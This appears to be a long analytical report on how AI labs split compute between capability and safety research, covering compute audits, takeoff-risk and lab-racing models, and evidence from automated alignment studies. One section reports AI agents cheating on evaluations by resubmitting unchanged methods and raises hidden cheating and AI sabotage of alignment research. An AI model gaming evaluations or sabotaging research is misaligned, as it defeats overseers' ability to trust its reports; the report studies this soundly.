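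When counting safety work, it may help to ask whether the lab would have done it if it cared only about its product. It would have done most training in following instructions anyway, so that training adds little to what competition already provides. It probably wouldn't have researched whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that it is unobserved. The answer is still a judgement, and the people best placed to judge are the lab's own employees.

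Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition that companies could not evade by reframing their work. They note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They want a narrower definition so that a company with a limit on capability research can put its remaining compute into safety and keep serving customers, because outside access spreads information about what models can do. In unclear cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible.

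The strict definition is sensible for a rule meant to slow AI progress, where the serious mistake is to miss a large capability project. It is less suitable for judging how much safety work a lab does, because it leaves out useful safety research that also makes models better, and the figures barely count researchers who read transcripts by hand. A share measured this way is best treated as a minimum. A board should ask for figures under both the strict and the broad definitions, and for both to be recalculated for earlier years whenever the lab changes its rules.

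### Checking a lab's labels

Dean and Larsen describe how an outsider could check how a lab uses its compute. The lab would log every job, with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used and, for research, the code and data. Each entry would list any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. The lab would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had labelled as non-capability work. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

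Their example of such a disclosure lists 64% of compute for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, with the rest serving customers or sitting idle. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from any lab's records. Even if everyone agreed on the logs, the company could say that it gives safety 4% of its compute, or 8% if it counts the classifiers as safety.

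Random samples catch large deceptions much better than small ones. If a fraction q of the compute labelled as non-capability work actually goes to capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects reveals it is 1 − (1 − q)^30. That chance is 96% when q is 10% but only 45% when q is 2%, although a lab that cheated by the same amount every two weeks would probably be caught before long. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises mislabelled work. This assumption is weak because a lab can describe a project that improves its models as work on reliability or honesty.

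Readers also can't tell from the logs what a lab does on compute it leaves out of them. Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about misclassification, because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. They want each company to state in its reports that it does neither, and to publish the reports in a venue where false statements carry legal penalties.

By one estimate, extra safeguards could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead them. That would be accurate enough to show whether capability research had fallen from two-thirds of a lab's compute to a fifth. But if the 6% is a share of all the lab's compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that Anthropic appears to use for safety research.

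## Estimating what more safety compute would achieve and what it would delay

If a lab moved a tenth of its compute from capability research to safety research, an 18-month stretch of AI development would take about 1.3 months longer, according to a model by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University. The lab would learn about safety roughly 37% faster during that time. It could avoid the delay by taking the compute from customers instead. The benefit is much harder to estimate than the delay, because it depends on how much each unit of compute improves safety, and nobody has measured that for highly capable systems.

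### What the model assumes

Gan's model comes from an unreviewed November 2026 working paper. It covers the takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At what Gan calls full speed, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

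The lab's total compute doubles every six months. Its own models also speed up its research, so by the end it progresses ten times as fast as at the start with the same compute. The rate of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving this compute slows the lab by only 29%. One reason might be that a lab with fewer chips drops its least promising experiments first.

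Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from then on. At full speed, the lab learns fast enough to halve the danger about every eight months, compared with what it would have been without that knowledge. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, s, so the speed of learning relative to full speed is:

0.5 + 0.5 × (s/5)^0.5

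If the lab doubles safety's share of its compute from 5% to 10%, it learns about a fifth faster. To learn twice as fast, it would have to raise that share to 45%, nine times the original.

In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the risk of it has two parts. State risk builds up every month that the lab spends at a given level of capability, because an AI system in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger system is dangerous in itself. The chance of catastrophe in a given month is roughly (h + kv)e^(−S), where h is state risk, k is step risk per unit of capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A lab that slows down is exposed to state risk for longer at each level, but it has more time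 to learn about safety before reaching the next one.

Gan takes the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and repeats the calculation with a 25% chance. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the 75% risk to 40%. The risk figures below therefore follow from these judgements about risk and aren't forecasts, but the delay doesn't depend on these judgements.

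### Moving ten points out of capability research

Suppose the lab cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 40% and raises safety research from 5% to 15%. To finish the takeoff period, it has to do as much capability research in total as it would have done in 18 months at full speed. Because compute doubles every six months and progress depends on its square root, the lab's capacity for research doubles every 12 months, a monthly growth rate of g = ln2/12. If T is the month in which the lab finishes, then:

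e^(gT) = 1 + (50/40)^0.5 × (e^(18g) − 1)

Since e^(18g) is about 2.83, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.118 × 1.83, or 3.04, and T is about 19.3 months. The delay is therefore 1.3 months, or nearly six weeks, compared with the seven weeks that the median record-holder has kept first place on Epoch AI's index. By the same formula, the lab in the running example, which moves ten units out of 38, would be delayed by about 1.8 months.

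This delay would be longer if compute weren't growing. A lab that falls behind schedule has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, so it makes up some of the lost time. With a fixed stock of chips, the same transfer would cause a delay of 2.1 months. If progress were also proportional to compute, the crude assumption used earlier, the delay would be 4.5 months. A director who hears a single figure for the delay should ask which of these assumptions it depends on.

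With a 15% safety share, the learning formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3^0.5, or 1.37. The lab also has 1.3 more months to learn, so by the end it knows 46% more about safety, in the model's units, than it would have at full speed. The table compares this with taking the same ten points from customers. The chances of catastrophe come from applying Gan's equations to these shares.

| | Full speed | Ten points from capability research | Ten points from customers |
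|---|---|---|---|
| Capability / safety / customers | 50 / 5 / 45 | 40 / 15 / 45 | 50 / 15 / 35 |
| End of takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 19.3 | Month 18 |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Safety knowledge at the end | 1 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Chance of catastrophe, if 75% at full speed | 75% | 53% | 57% |
| Chance of catastrophe, if 25% at full speed | 25% | 15% | 16% |

On these assumptions, most of the reduction in risk comes from the extra safety compute, and the delay adds a few more points. A lab level with its rivals would therefore get most of the benefit even if it didn't slow down at all.

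### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Customers would lose ten of their 45 points, or 22% of their compute. Gan assumes that they value the last unit of compute half as much as the average unit, so they would lose only about 12% of the value of the service during the takeoff period. If the compute came from capability research instead, customers would keep all of theirs but wait longer for better models.

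Customers might also wait longer for more compute. In this model, a lab no longer needs chips for capability research once the takeoff period ends. If it can switch all of those chips to customers at once, customers' share of the compute rises from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot of service with each month of delay. Gan finds that the compute for extra safety research should then come from customers' share, because this adds more safety for each unit of service they lose. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose little from delay, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. In the baseline, it should come only from customers if their share at the end would be above about 64%.

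Where the compute for extra safety work should come from also depends on how much the lab already uses for research. If capability research takes more than about 64% of the lab's compute, a small cut causes so little delay that the compute should come from there in either case. It should come from serving customers in either case if capability research takes less than 42%. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research. But excluding free users and safety research lowers the figure to about 62%, which still includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Gan accepts that the true share could be below the dividing line, and it looks too close to that line to tell which side it is on.

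How customers value extra compute matters at least as much. If its value to them falls off faster than Gan assumes, their losses grow quickly as compute is taken away, so capability research should give up the compute even when customers could use every freed chip. If it falls off more slowly, customers should give up the compute even when they could use none of the freed chips. Nobody has a good estimate of this for the services labs will sell during a takeoff period, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the model to decide who gives up compute.

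When the sacrifice is small, whether a lab also slows capability research makes little difference to the risk. Gan's main case allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the value of their service during the takeoff period. Within that limit, the risk under the best plan that takes nothing from capability research is within one percentage point of the risk under the best plan that also slows it. This result is more useful for closely matched labs because a lab without any lead could use the first plan.

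But Gan treats the lab's stock of chips as given, so the model leaves out how lost revenue could slow a real lab's research later. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, so the effect might not appear within 18 months. It would be more serious over five years, or for a lab that needs this year's revenue to persuade investors to pay for next year's data centres.

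### Why early spending does more

With the same 11.5% limit, a lab that keeps its safety share constant can devote 14.8% of its compute to safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25% to begin with, using more early lowers it to 14%. In the best schedule Gan found, the lab puts over a third of all its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the time it has made half of its capability gains.

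Knowledge gained early lowers the risk at every later stage, so it helps for longer than knowledge gained in the last month, which lowers the risk only for that month. Diverting a given share of compute from customers to safety also deprives them of far less early on, when the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

This seems to contradict the earlier argument that a lab should save its lead for the end, when AIs can do a year of safety work in a few months. Which schedule is better depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as models improve. Gan's baseline assumes no improvement. Even if productivity tripled over the takeoff period, the lab should still reduce safety compute relative to customer compute during that period. A rise of more than 3.2-fold would be needed to reverse this, and even that might not be enough. Someone who expects AI to make alignment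 research ten times faster can reasonably reject the early schedule.

Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips, so a 5% share includes twice as many chips after six months but doesn't speed up learning. If the part of safety research that uses compute also sped up with the square root of the lab's total compute, growth in compute would no longer be a reason to spend early, although the other reasons would remain.

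The resulting risks are still very high. Even if customers gave up 69% of the value of their service during the takeoff period and capability research slowed somewhat, the chance of catastrophe would be 21%, assuming freed chips could serve customers at the end. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same measures would lower it to about 5%. Both results are well above the 1% limits that some people want for narrower harms.

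A lab might instead promise to keep the risk in each month below a ceiling. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) finds that to meet a tight monthly ceiling, a lab must acquire a minimum amount of safety knowledge before its deadline for finishing. With an 18-month takeoff period and at most 12 months of delay, the lab has 30 months to do so. If it learns too slowly, it can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline, however it divides its chips.

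### Four assumptions that could change the answer

Gan's baseline assumes that safety research doesn't advance capability, but Gan also tests a case in which five units of safety compute advance it as much as one unit of capability research. By the model's formula, the transfer from capability research would then delay the lab by one month instead of 1.3. A transfer from customers would make the dangerous system arrive about six days earlier, so a lab that funded safety this way to gain time would lose a little instead.

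Planning is also harder when safety work might improve models. If it does, customers lose less, so the lab can do more of it within the same limit. A regulator who doesn't know this in advance has to set a lower safety share, which could make the chance of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than necessary. In the cases Gan tests where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing how productive safety research is raises that chance by at most 0.15 points. A lab could therefore plan better by finding out early whether its safety projects also advance capability.

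The second assumption is that safety research works fairly well. If it were a quarter as productive as assumed and the underlying dangers were unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be 98% at full speed and 97% with a constant 14.5% safety share. Slowing down makes a lab safer only if it learns enough in the extra time. If the lab learned nothing from this research, moving compute from capability to safety research would increase the risk, because the lab would spend longer at each dangerous level without becoming safer.

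Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If state risk instead continued from its final level and fell only as knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe would be nearly 100% at full speed and 99% with the extra safety compute.

Finally, the model contains only one lab. The 12-month limit on delay represents a rival that needs about a year to catch up, and no lab appears to have a lead that large today. A delay of 1.3 months is well within the limit, but a real lab could lose first place because of it.

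### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated what a whole society should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. He started from the value that American agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000).

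What people should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the chance of extinction after spending x is:

(1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the spread of Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

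Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it, for instance if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't say exactly how much to spend.

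Gan and Jones assume very different returns on safety spending, and neither measured them. In Jones's model, society spends more than a year and a half of GDP to cut a 1% risk by a third. If we put the same 1% risk into Gan's equations, one lab could lower it to about 0.6% by moving ten percentage points of its compute from customers to safety.

Jones's argument most strongly supports the view that labs spend too little on safety. A lab that considers only its owners' lost investment, and not the lives everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, will spend less on safety than society would want. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

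The argument is much less useful for choosing a lab's budget. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually worthwhile, which is roughly $290 billion for the United States, but nobody could spend that much well without first knowing what to spend it on. The sum is about 400 times what Anthropic would spend on safety compute in a year if its week in July was typical, and 16 times what it was spending on all its compute in the first half of 2026.

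### What AI researchers have managed so far

The best evidence that labs can use compute to do safety work comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents trained small models to stop behaving badly in ten ways, including lying under pressure, flattering users and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on a single chip and check how the model's scores changed. The agents shared their results, and another copy of Claude checked their code for forbidden shortcuts.

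The best methods reduced all ten problems, and also worked on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the best human idea.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks. The 28 human researchers had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. They had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems, and they couldn't see its results and try again. The agents tried about 150 methods for each problem, and the published result is the best of these, so luck inflates it somewhat. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, and say their human participants may not have matched the strongest researchers at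 the leading labs.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips they used for training. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour. At $960 a run, Anthropic's estimated safety compute of $2 million a day could pay for about 2,000 runs a day, and the lab would run out of good tests long before it ran out of compute.

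Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a lab would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing the model's score on that same audit, and the released version's training had to address much more than those ten problems.

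The researchers caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. A model that tried harder to hide its cheating might be more difficult to catch.

These results support the idea that a lab can turn compute into progress on problems it can already measure. They don't show whether returns diminish as Gan assumes, because the researchers didn't compare different amounts of compute for the whole effort. Gan also measures safety knowledge by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how much that chance falls when a small model lies less often on a test.

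### What more compute can't buy

Serial steps limit how much time a lab can save by adding chips. Suppose a project takes 12 months, four of them spent on serial steps. Tripling the lab's compute would at best cut the other eight months to about 2.7, so the project would take 6.7 months. With unlimited compute, it would still take four months.

The agents in Anthropic's study learned quickly because each training run took only half an hour. The five agents tried about 150 methods per problem in two days, or roughly 30 rounds each. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If each round took five days, 30 consecutive rounds would take five months. More chips would let the lab run more agents in parallel, but each agent would still have to wait for a result before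 building on it. Capability researchers often get faster feedback, so safety could fall behind even if both groups had the same compute.

Experienced people are also scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported having far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. If AI can take over the experiments, a small safety team can get much more done, which gives the lab a good reason to allocate it more compute. But people still have to decide which dangers to test for and whether a test measures the right thing. A lab could hire more of these people from its rivals, but that wouldn't increase the total number working on safety.

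Checking the work can become the next bottleneck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a lab could fail after handing alignment research to AIs. The AIs might sabotage the research, or people and AIs might fail to find a solution and know they had failed. The paper concentrates on the third, in which the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice, so the lab believes it has succeeded. Extra compute would produce more research for the same few people to check, and if they hurried, this failure could become more likely.

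A lab may also need an idea that nobody has had yet. In Anthropic's study, the agents mostly improved on methods from published research. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and for power-seeking 95% did. When the researchers accepted only proposals that another AI judged to be new, the agents found more original methods. In a separate audit, these methods did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. So compute can produce some originality, though not reliably. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help, which suggests that a lack of ideas didn't limit their results on these ten problems.

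Some safety work is short of compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that some research programmes need large amounts of it for experiments, and others need it later, to monitor models in use. A safety team with experiments waiting in a queue would benefit from more compute straight away. Before approving a transfer of ten points, directors could ask the team what it would run in the first month, how long each result would take, and who would check it. If the team can't answer, it may need more people or better tests first.

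## Allowing for how rival labs respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for modelling competition between labs. By that formula, if one of three level labs moved a tenth of its compute into safety research and was delayed 1.3 months as a result, its chance of becoming the commercial leader would fall from 33% to about 31%. That loss seems small for three times as much safety compute, but the lab would bear all of it while its rivals shared the benefit. In the same model, three competing labs therefore get through the takeoff period almost four times as fast as they would under a rule that bound them all.

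Earlier models dealt with parts of this problem. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be safe. In 2023, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied compute prices and safety subsidies. Cheaper chips could let a lab do more safety research, but a lab in a close race also has a reason to use them for capability research. In a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn showed that when an industry's fixed resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed.

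### What a month of delay costs one lab

Gan extends the last section's takeoff model from one lab to several. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to give to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future business of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also gains commercial leadership, a prize worth Π. For three labs, Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times B, or half of the industry's total value.

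Arriving early improves a lab's odds of the prize without guaranteeing it. If lab n finishes in month T_n, its chance of winning is:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

The number κ (kappa) sets how much timing matters. Gan uses 0.075. At that value, a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would win 55% of the time.

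A lab that delays by a month waits longer for its money, which lowers its expected value by r, or 0.25%. The delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize. When N labs are level and the prize makes up a fraction π of the industry's value, this lowers the lab's expected value by a further κ(N−1)π/N. For three labs, with κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, that is 2.5%, so the total loss is 2.75%.

Against this, the lab gains some safety. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every lab delays by a month. (A cumulative hazard of H means a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so for small values the two are nearly equal.) Each lab creates one Nth of the danger, so if only one of them delays, the hazard falls by V/N. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

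V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A common rule delays all the labs together, so they get the whole of V and no lab's odds change. The delay is then worthwhile for them if V is at least r, which is 0.25% a month. For a lab acting alone, V must be at least 33 times as high.

If a month's delay by all three labs lowered cumulative hazard by 0.05, each lab would give up 0.25% of its expected value and gain about 5%, so all three would want a rule that delayed everyone. A lab that delayed alone would give up 2.75% and gain about 1.7%, so none would choose to, even though their directors understood the danger and wanted to avoid it.

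### What the labs do in equilibrium

Each extra month of delay removes less danger than the one before, so labs slow down until V has fallen to their hurdle. The table shows Gan's results when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
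| Three competing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four competing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the common rule could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the best possible result would be a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

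Labs compete harder when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller share of the danger. In these figures, adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. When Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case.

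The directions of these results are more believable than their sizes. The labs in this model earn nothing from customers along the way, so they lose no revenue whether they give research 95% of their compute or almost none of it. The shares of compute are also sensitive to modest changes in the hurdle. Raising it from 8.3% to 10.6% increases research's share from half to the maximum the model allows.

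Labs in the model race because they want the prize and because each counts only part of the danger. A government might weaken the first reason by making leadership less valuable, and the second by making labs liable for more of the harm they cause. If the prize stops depending on speed, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If each lab already has to count all the danger that its own research adds, the same change removes only 39% of the gap. The average of these two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, so the prize is then no longer the larger reason.

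### One careful lab, a safety minimum or full publication

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the share that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. They cut because the careful lab is no longer competing, and each of them gains less from speed with one serious rival than with two. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the labs would get if all three cut to 0.06%.

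A less drastic cut achieves a similar fraction. If one lab goes down to 10%, its rivals stay at 46% and the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three go down to 10%. A careful lab makes everyone safer, but it gives up most of its chance of the prize for less than a third of the risk reduction a shared rule would achieve.

Gan also tests a minimum for safety research that leaves labs free to choose their speed. If every lab has to give safety 25% of its compute instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which is all they have left. They speed up because the extra safety knowledge already removes some of the danger, so a month of delay reduces the risk by less, while arriving early is worth as much as before. By Gan's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46% if the labs had stayed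 at 50%, so the faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

A real lab couldn't take all the compute from its customers, so the actual response would probably be smaller. Even in the model, the minimum is worth having, but it leaves the hurdle unchanged. With the same 25% for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

Full publication would have the same effect on speed as a common rule. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, they would all work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would then make every lab arrive sooner, and its own odds of the prize would stay at one third. Its research would speed up the industry by only one Nth as much as if all the labs had done it, and would add one Nth as much danger. Because the speedup and the danger shrink by the same factor, the lab would stop where V equals r.

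This depends on complete and immediate publication. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can use it to get ahead. Gan acknowledges both problems, and also that foreign rivals would read the findings, which seems the most serious problem. The model contains only labs that would respond to a shared frontier by slowing down, but a careless outsider who now needs four to seven months to catch up could start level with everyone else if the findings were published. Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to keep its discoveries secret for that reason.

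### The odds after a delay of 1.3 months

For the lab that moves ten percentage points of its compute, the exact delay is 1.27 months. If its two rivals carry on as before, its chance of the prize is:

e^(−0.075 × 1.27) / (e^(−0.075 × 1.27) + 2) = 0.909 / 2.909 = 31.2%

Each rival's chance rises to 34.4%. The lab in the running example, with its delay of about 1.8 months, would have about a 30% chance.

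The result depends heavily on κ, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that three competing labs give half of their compute to capability research, then calculates the value of κ that would make this their best choice. So the 8.3% hurdle is the value of V when research takes half of the compute, and the prize accounts for whatever part of it the other two terms don't. If κ were half as large, the labs would give research only 8% of their compute and the risk would be 49%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value would have the same effect, because only the product of κ and that share matters here.

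| Improvement in odds from a month's head start | Chance of the prize after a delay of 1.27 months |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| 4% (half of Gan's κ) | 32.3% |
| 8% (Gan's κ) | 31.2% |
| 16% (twice Gan's κ) | 29.2% |
| 100% | 17% |

A director who thinks 31% is too optimistic is probably thinking of the market in the last row, where being a month early doubles a lab's odds. The model does not rule out such a market.

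No value of κ can make it best for the labs to give research half of their compute if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, a month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by only 0.31 percentage points. That is less than the 0.75% hurdle that applies without any prize, so the labs would race even harder than Gan assumes, to get their money sooner. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. If lab directors hold similar views, a contest for leadership isn't needed to explain why they are going fast.

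### Why a lab might still refuse

The model already includes each lab's interest in surviving, because it multiplies the lab's payoff by the chance that no catastrophe happens. The labs in the model still race, so this interest alone is not enough to make them careful.

In the ten-point example, concern for survival favours the transfer, at least if the danger is large. If the last section's figures are applied to a single lab, the transfer lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. If one lab in three makes the transfer and the others don't respond, the industry's risk falls to about 69%. The chance of survival rises from 25% to 31%, which increases the expected value of the lab's business by about 23%. The lower odds of the prize and the later arrival reduce that value by about 3.4%. A lab that believed these numbers should make the transfer without waiting for the others.

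Now suppose the lab's directors think the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 10%, and the transfer removes the same proportion of the lab's own danger. The industry's risk falls only to about 8.6%. That makes survival 1.6% more likely, which doesn't make up for the 3.4% loss. The gain equals the loss when the risk at full speed is about 20%. Two labs with the same safety team, budget and rivals could therefore make opposite decisions if one's directors put the risk at 10% and the other's put it at 30%.

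A board that accepts the 75% figure may also refuse. If a month's head start doubles a lab's odds, the transfer takes away about a quarter of the lab's expected value, slightly more than the better chance of survival adds. Directors may also doubt that the safety research will work as well as the model assumes, or expect the safety team to make another request. Four delays of the same size would reduce the lab's chance of the prize to about 25%.

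If they took the compute from customers instead, they would lose some revenue but avoid a two-percentage-point drop in their chance of leading. That may well be the better choice for a lab that expects the takeoff period to begin soon.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, labs choose their speed once, so none can slow down on the condition that the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other has done. Each can develop at any speed from zero to one, while safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits.

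A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself, moving at speed g to stay level with safety. If both switch from pacing to racing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β), because its rival's progress cancels part of the gain from its own. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1−g)α. The outcome depends on these two cutoffs.

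An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm gains by changing. If the hazard from racing is below the first cutoff, the firms race, and permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium. If the hazard is above the second cutoff, an all-out race isn't an equilibrium, because either firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are possible. Two firms that expect each other to race will race, even though they could have paced each other and both been better off.

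In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. A firm with a small lead considers pacing itself until its rival catches up, then going back to full speed. If the rival races throughout, this earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader therefore refuses to pace itself, although doing so would earn it only 1.5% less.

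Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and an all-out race would no longer be an equilibrium. In the model nobody can affect g, but real labs can, by doing and publishing safety research. A lab that publishes a good alignment method therefore gives its rivals both the method and a reason to slow down. Patience also helps, because the worst dangers of a long race come late and an impatient firm gives them less weight.

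Firms can deter each other from racing by threatening to race in return. Each paces itself as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat is useless if neither can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, and a firm's rival first learns how capable the model is at release. Suppose both firms are pacing at half speed and one secretly goes to full speed. After six months it has a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it can keep that lead even if its rival then starts racing.

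When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain restraint however open they are, and above the upper one they can do so even if they hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a lab and report on its unreleased models could shorten the delay. Labs do have progress to hide, as OpenAI showed when it matched Anthropic's record score within eight days.

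The two papers differ on whether a voluntary promise to go slowly could last. Gan says it wouldn't, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh show that it could if labs can detect a breach quickly and respond to it. Their assumptions are more realistic on this point, but they generously assume that firms know exactly how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous. Real labs would have to agree on where that line is, and a lab that wanted to go faster could always argue that safety had advanced further than its rivals thought. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms start close enough to the line for a pause to let safety catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leading firm keeps racing.

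### People and language models in a simulated race

All of these models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2.

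Unsafe choices also put the winner's earnings at risk, but not the losers'. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

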